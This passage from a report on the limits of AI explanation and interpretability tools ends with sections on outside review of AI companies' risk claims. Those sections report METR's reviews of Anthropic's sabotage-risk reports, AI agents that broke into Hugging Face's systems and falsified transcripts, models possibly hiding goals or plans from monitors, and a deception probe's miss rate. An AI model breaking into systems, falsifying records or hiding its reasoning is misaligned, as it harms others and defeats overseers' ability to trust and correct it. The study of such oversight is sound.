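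| Recognise a forecast from altered data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. The researchers had made the household's recent consumption too low in winter and too high in summer. The language model that wrote the texts described the resulting forecasts as if they made sense, and the judges became half as likely to notice a problem. The texts seem to have made the judges more trusting in general, which did no harm when the forecast was normal.

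In the second experiment, some judges saw a text about a different week. They were right 45.8% of the time, and their average confidence was 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.95 with the correct text and 3.81 with no text. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that having a text raises confidence regardless of its content. That is plausible, but the differences are small, and the increase with the wrong text narrowly missed statistical significance. The judges were also language models, and people may react differently, so the experiments need repeating with human readers.

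Lukassen and colleagues recommend a separate warning about unusual data, placed before the text so that readers don't overlook the problem in fluent prose. The warning would have to be based on combinations of inputs. Electricity use that is suspiciously low in January may be normal in July, so checking each number separately could miss the January anomaly.

A written explanation can also contradict the scores it describes. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission. They checked whether each text correctly described the three most important inputs as counting for or against the person. Accuracy ranged from 71.2% for GPT-4o mini to 98.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 86% of the errors, the text presented an input in the person's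 favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision.

Such errors can sound reasonable. In the promotion data, one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. Because more women than men had that much experience, the model correctly identified whether the most important input helped or hurt for 37% of women and 70% of men. When all three top inputs favoured a student, two other language models sometimes invented a problem, such as past difficulties for someone who had never failed a class.

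Software can catch many contradictions between a language model's text and the SHAP values it describes before anyone reads the text. Van den Bulck and colleagues used another language model to extract each text's claims, then compared the claims with the SHAP values. They checked the extraction by hand for 100 texts, and it was fully correct for 94. A tool could run the same comparison and reject any text that fails, but a text that passes could still repeat a misleading SHAP value.

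This check matters more if the tool hides the numbers. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (Darm, Alpturk and colleagues, 2026) describes software that recommends a pressure and a roller speed to people who operate ore-crushing machines. A language model then explains to them why the recommendations have changed. In one example, the software recommended 3 bar less pressure because a coarser product target lowered the recommendation by about 3.5 bar and coarser ore raised it by 0.5 bar.

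Darm and colleagues got informal feedback from three experts, who found the explanations helpful but consistently skipped the detailed breakdown and looked for the recommendation. One didn't understand the section on what the SHAP values meant. The team therefore put a one-sentence summary first and removed the raw values. This made the text easier to use, but operators lost one way to notice if it contradicted the calculation. The team plans a proper user study.

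Other professionals also seem unlikely to read every detail. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, eight clinicians favoured combining several kinds of explanation. One suggested showing SHAP by default, with counterfactuals a click away. That would keep the screen simple, but people often don't open optional material. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, only 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at the SHAP explanations for their shifts, and the study didn't test whether those 82 understood them. A warning that could change a decision should therefore go in the first line.

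### Changing what the software shows and asks

Developers could also change the tools' ordinary screens and defaults.

| Change | Mistake it targets | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Make the user choose a reference group | Comparing a case with an unsuitable group by accident | A poor choice made on purpose |
| Show how results vary across runs | Treating a chance ranking as settled | An error common to every run |
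| Run a null model by default | Crediting training with a result that a random network can match | A misreading of a sound result |
| Withhold unstable results | Acting on noise | A stable answer to the wrong question |
| Ask for the user's judgement first | Accepting the output without thinking | A mistake that the user and the model share |

If SHAP required a reference group, it could also name the group in the chart's title, such as "compared with approved applicants near the cut-off". Oliveira e Silva and colleagues hid the reference group from their participants, so their study doesn't show whether naming it would help. In the same study, the version that did best on a common faithfulness test replaced unknown inputs with zero, which makes little sense for a loan applicant. That gives developers a reason not to choose a default by faithfulness score alone.

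A tool could show variation by repeating the calculation and giving a range for each score. Two inputs with overlapping ranges could share a rank. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, studied a related kind of warning with 418 people in the UK. Participants judged an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions, each with a risk score, a reliability score and a saliency map. Beforehand, one group saw that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the assessment and the map.

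This was the only one of five introductions that reliably affected how closely people's trust in individual assessments tracked the AI's performance. The set of lesions people saw had a much larger effect, and their trust did not track the AI's performance any better as they gained experience. A warning at the start is therefore unlikely to be enough, and showing the model's confidence may not be enough either. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

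A null model suits probes especially well. In the earlier email example, the software could print "78% accurate; 71% with random weights", which even a user who had never heard of null models would understand. The user would sometimes need another comparison, because comparing against random weights doesn't rule out every shortcut.

A tool can reasonably withhold an unstable ranking when the user can do without it. A data scientist can wait for a larger sample, but a US lender has to give a refused applicant specific reasons, so the lender's software should treat instability as a fault to fix before those reasons are sent. Withholding can also slow people down. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports that removing direct answers from AI systems reduced over-reliance, but often added time and didn't reliably help people judge when to rely on the AI. That research was about language models' answers, and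 people may find it easier to do without an unstable SHAP chart.

*PaperTrail* also reports that simple disclaimers can work if they stay on the screen. In a short text, though, a disclaimer leaves less room for the explanation. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained law school admissions decisions in up to 250 words, it told 38% of non-white applicants, but only 12% of white ones, that attributes such as race had played no part. Explanations with this disclaimer covered 10.7% of the less important inputs, compared with 23.6% for those without it. Putting standard warnings outside the generated text would keep them from taking up that space.

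Asking for the user's judgement first has more direct support. Ventura and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of design reduced over-reliance on AI advice, even when explanations were available. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) recommends a related approach, asking users why the AI might be wrong.

Data scientists could use the same idea when they review a model. Before drawing a SHAP chart, the software could prompt them to name the three inputs that should matter most, then show their answer beside the chart. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people who saw charts with swapped names might have been more suspicious if they had first written down that education should matter. However, the experiment tested people who were using advice to make decisions, so its result may not apply to people approving a model.

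### Models that people can read directly

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black-box ones. As Günther and colleagues note, she warned that explanations added afterwards can be "misleading and often wrong". A separate explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. When the match is imperfect, a reader who sees only the explanation can't tell where it is wrong. A short scorecard or decision tree avoids this problem because people can read the calculation itself.

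The usual objection to simple models is that they predict less accurately, while SHAP can explain any model. A lender can measure the difference by training both kinds on past loans and testing them on later ones. If the simple model is nearly as accurate, the lender has little reason to use a complex one that needs a separate explanation. If it is much less accurate, using it also harms applicants, because the lender will wrongly refuse more of them.

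Even a readable type of model can be too large to read. One of the explanation cards comes from a decision tree ten levels deep, which can have 1,024 end points. A person can follow the path for one applicant but can't take in the whole tree. Models that read chest X-rays are harder to make readable because their inputs are pixels, and a short rule about individual pixels would mean nothing to a doctor.

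Readable models can also make people overconfident. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which greater interpretability sometimes had this effect. In Kaur and colleagues' 2024 experiment, people with charts of an additive model did hardly any better than SHAP users. Choosing a readable model removes the risk that the explanation misrepresents it, but people still have to notice when something in the model makes no sense, such as a spike at age 38.

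## Do training, reporting rules and outside review help?

Outside review of an organisation's conclusions has had the clearest successes, because reviewers have persuaded a developer to correct specific claims. Training the people who read the output of interpretability tools has had mixed results. The main reporting rules for clinical models focus on things other than explanations.

### Teaching people when to doubt an explanation

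A tutorial can help some people and harm others. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), participants did two batches of tasks with help from an AI system, and some took a tutorial before the second batch. The tutorial helped people who had overrated their own ability, harmed those who had underrated it, and made no difference to those who had judged it accurately. On average it had no significant effect, so an employer who looked only at the average would miss these differences. Offering the tutorial only to overconfident staff might work better, but that would need testing.

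People can also feel better informed without becoming more cautious. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) taught 141 people about language models by having them role-play as a model in training. They rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for 133 people in a control group. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 with the role-play and from 4.91 to 4.54 without it.

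Neither experiment taught people to read attributions. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) came closer by giving participants tutorials on the words a model used to tell deceptive texts from genuine ones. Participants found the tutorials useful but couldn't understand why particular words suggested that a text was deceptive or genuine. Someone who memorises that "Chicago" suggests deception can imitate the model but won't know when the rule fails.

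Some people don't take in even the basics of a tutorial. *CoAX* (2026) gave online participants a tutorial on its explanations and then a simple comprehension test. Based on the test, the researchers excluded 165 people and kept 335, so about a third had either misunderstood the display or not paid attention. Excluding them makes sense in a study of how people use explanations they understand, but a hospital can't exclude that large a share of its doctors.

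Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) found that people who could usually do the task unaided still followed wrong recommendations, even when they were warned that confidence was very low and knew enough to understand the warning.

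Knowing about AI may help people interpret some displays but not others. In *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), notes on which features mattered most helped HR managers interpret a recruiting dashboard only if they already knew a lot about AI. Detailed notes on the model's criteria lowered scores at every level of knowledge, and the best-informed managers' scores fell from 2.48 to 2.04. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people who had taken part in earlier studies of explanations better understood what an explanation stated. They might have learned from practice, or people who are good at such studies might keep signing up for them.

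*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians practise with deliberately wrong AI advice and make their own assessment before seeing the AI's. A decisive trial of such a course would recruit people who use explanations at work and randomly assign half of them to an unrelated course of the same length. Everyone would then review a mixture of sound and faulty models, and the researchers would measure:

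- how well people predict the model's decisions with and without the explanation, as *CoAX* did
- how often people change a correct first judgement to a wrong one after seeing the output, and how often they do the reverse
- how many sound models people reject, because a course that taught them to distrust everything would also catch more faults
- whether any improvement remains six months later

Trainees should also produce some of the explanations themselves. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* reports that when 20 operators scanned the same five patients, the AI system's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. Similarly, a test that used only finished SHAP charts would miss mistakes in choosing a reference group.

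If the explanations come from a chatbot, researchers should score its advice separately from the user's answers. A trained user might get better advice by asking better questions, without getting better at spotting bad advice. Koyuturk (2026) scored the two separately in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, a study of training about chatbots' tendency to agree with their users.

### Rules for clinical papers

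For studies of clinical prediction models, TRIPOD+AI (2024) sets out what researchers should report, and PROBAST+AI (2025) helps readers assess a study's quality and risk of bias. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026) say in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* that both guidelines focus more on complete methods and bias than on how to produce and check explanations. Still, if researchers share their data and code, as TRIPOD+AI advises, a sceptical reader can recalculate the SHAP values with another reference group. TRIPOD+AI also has a tool for scoring compliance, but a high score would show only that a paper reported the recommended items.

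Zhang, Xu and Smith propose three further checks. They say researchers should confirm that the explanations make clinical sense, repeat the SHAP analysis on 1,000 resampled datasets or with several seeds to see whether the ranking holds, and assess whether the top inputs fit established medical knowledge. A model fails if its explanations depend mainly on inputs without a plausible mechanism.

The stability check is worthwhile, and a plausibility check would probably have caught the model that relied on visits from a priest. But a plausibility check can also encourage the error it is meant to prevent, because it treats a believable explanation as a sign of a sound model. The paper's main example is a model by Yang and colleagues that predicts *E. coli* infection in intensive care with an AUROC of 0.745. SHAP ranked gender, age, sepsis, sedatives and potassium as the model's main predictors.

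A doctor could think of a mechanism for each of these. Sedated patients often have catheters, for instance, which can let bacteria in. But sedation, like low potassium in the gallbladder study, may just be a sign that a patient is very ill. The researchers had also already narrowed the inputs to 28 clinically relevant ones, so almost any five of them would have looked reasonable at the top of the list.

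Zhang, Xu and Smith warn that SHAP values are not evidence of causes, and they recommend using causal diagrams to judge plausibility. These diagrams record what researchers already believe, so a SHAP ranking that agrees with one may only reflect their choice of inputs. None of the three checks uses a null model, which would be easy to add. The researchers could train several copies of the model on shuffled outcomes, then ask doctors to pick out the SHAP ranking from the real model. If the doctors couldn't, their view that a ranking made clinical sense would not be evidence of what the model had learned.

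The paper also describes item 12e in TRIPOD+AI as a recommendation to report measures of performance in one passage and as a requirement for transparent explanation in another. A researcher who relied on the second passage might think a SHAP chart satisfied an item about performance. The paper reports no results from its three proposed checks for Yang and colleagues' model. It also refers to 52,554 patients with *E. coli* infections, but that was the size of the whole dataset, and only 4,157 patients had such an infection.

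### Separate validation in banks

Banks have long had separate teams to check their models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, advised that people who neither built nor use a model should generally validate it. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) adapts such practices to machine learning. It grew out of discussions among banks in a working group convened under an OCC project. It covers validating new models, monitoring them after deployment and managing models from vendors. It also treats the choice and validation of explanation tools as a risk to manage, so a bank following it would check those tools as well as the credit model.

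A validator also has to look at the whole decision. In one of FinRegLab's examples, a lender automatically approves applicants with a score of 700 or higher, refuses those below 600 and may analyse the rest further. If an employee or a separate rule led the lender to refuse someone with a score of 650, SHAP values could describe the score perfectly but omit the reason for the refusal.

Separate validators have less reason to defend a model than its builders do, but they may have the same gaps in knowledge. FinRegLab notes that familiarity with machine learning varies widely among lenders, their employees and regulators' staff. A validator who learned SHAP from the same tutorial as the builders could accept the same unsuitable reference group. The framework mainly reflects the experience of large banks that build their own models. A small lender that buys a model and its explanations from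 one vendor may have nobody who can repeat the calculation.

### What METR found in Anthropic's arguments

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments that the risk from its models is low. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts, a critique by one of Anthropic's teams and sample data from its alignment tests. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low but found parts of the argument weak.

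Anthropic had cited exercises in which auditors found problems that researchers had planted in a model. METR replied that these problems were broad, common and easy to trigger, so the exercises provided little evidence about whether auditors would catch rare or subtle ones. It also asked Anthropic to identify which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong.

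In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* assessed two easily confused claims that Anthropic had made about Claude Opus 4.6. The first was that Anthropic's alignment assessment, which included interpretability work, had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. METR agreed. The second was that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. METR rated its agreement with this claim as "Uncertain", because the model might recognise tests and the assessment had missed some less serious misbehaviour.

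METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but said it was confident partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR's review mentions interpretability only when quoting Anthropic's claim about the assessment, so METR does not appear to have relied much on evidence about the model's internals.

METR also objected to how Anthropic summarised a staff survey. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees thought better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that another Anthropic report did not adequately support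 its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

The later reviews show why access to internal information matters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and called their review relatively lightweight. They agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. In November, METR had much more internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models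 might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Reviewers can't use evidence about a model's internals if nobody collects it. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR's 91-page report never uses the word "interpretability". The investigators couldn't query the main model and found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. A record of the model's internal activity might have helped, though Henry acknowledges that current tools struggle with long tasks like these.

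### Reviewing one claim

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that plans to audit AI companies are premature because the companies don't yet make structured claims that an outsider could clearly verify or refute. Part of a reviewer's job is therefore to turn a vague claim into one that evidence could contradict.

Suppose a retailer wants to let an AI agent issue refunds without staff approval. It runs a deception probe on 2,000 test transcripts, using a threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary chats, and the probe flags none of them. The retailer reports, "The probe found no deception, so the model is safe to deploy."

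A reviewer should be suspicious that the probe raised no alarms, because a 1% false-positive rate should produce about 20 false alarms even if every transcript were honest. Either the threshold doesn't suit long refund sessions or somebody set up the probe incorrectly. The retailer resets the threshold using refund transcripts that staff have checked by hand, then runs the probe again. This time it raises 20 alarms, and staff find that all 20 flagged transcripts are honest. The reviewer then asks five more questions.

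| Question | Answer | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| What did the probe learn from? | Statements that followed instructions to be honest or to lie | It may miss false reports that nobody asked for |
| How well does a null model do? | On 40 planted false reports, the probe catches 24. A probe on a copy with random weights catches 12 | The wording of the planted cases may give some of them away |
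| What is the miss rate? | 16 of 40, or 40% | Some false reports could have gone unnoticed in the test |
| Which cases did the test cover? | Refunds below $100, with cooperative customers | It provides no evidence about large refunds or fraud |
| Which decision depends on the result? | Whether to remove staff approval | A missed false report could cost money |

The miss rate puts a limit on what the test can rule out. If a share *p* of the agent's reports are false and the probe catches 60% of them, the chance that it catches none in 2,000 transcripts is (1 − 0.6*p*)²⁰⁰⁰. The retailer can find the highest plausible value of *p* by setting that chance to 5%:

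$$(1-0.6p)^{2000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.25\%$$

The test is therefore compatible with up to one false report in every 400, or 2,500 a month if the agent handled a million refunds. The true rate could be higher if real false reports are harder to detect than the planted ones, as METR suspected about Anthropic's audit exercises. The detection rate is also uncertain, because detecting 24 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of about 45% to 74%. At 45%, the limit rises to one in 300.

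The reviewer could accept the narrower claim that, in tests of small refunds, the probe caught 60% of planted false reports and found none that weren't planted. That result doesn't justify removing staff approval for large refunds. The retailer could also check the agent's reports against its payment records, which would expose a false claim to have issued a refund even if the probe missed it. If the retailer would have kept staff approval whatever the probe showed, it shouldn't cite the probe as a reason for its decision.

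### What review costs

Most of these questions take a lot of work to answer, because somebody has to plant false reports, check transcripts by hand and run a null model. The reporting steps in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cover some of this work, but a reviewer also needs to know how the retailer handles refunds. A small company could spend less by keeping a human in charge of the decision.

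Reviewers have less time when companies release models every few months. METR's 2025 review took about ten weeks. The review of Opus 4.6 took three weeks, and by the time it finished, the public had been using the model for weeks. A review that finishes after release can still lead to better monitoring or a correction, but it comes too late to prevent earlier harm.

Outside reviewers' access usually comes with conditions. Anthropic could veto both the March and October 2026 reviews, although it published no veto or redaction that changed METR's conclusions. In 2025 METR wanted to compare the company's answers with what individual employees believed, but it had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. Anthropic's August 2026 report also contains a review by Claude, according to its contents list, but an assessment by the developer's own model does not replace an independent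 one.

Corrections can also make the original argument look stronger than it was. Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report after METR's first comments, and METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. METR recommends that people read its review of the original version. Someone who read only the corrected report would not know how many problems the reviewers had found, which is evidence of how many they might have missed.

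A completed checklist can also give false reassurance. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing about misbehaviour in its reasoning. A model penalised this way might learn to hide its plans instead of abandoning them. Anthropic first answered that any such training pressure was negligible. A reviewer who checked only that the form was complete would have accepted this, but METR asked for details. Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.
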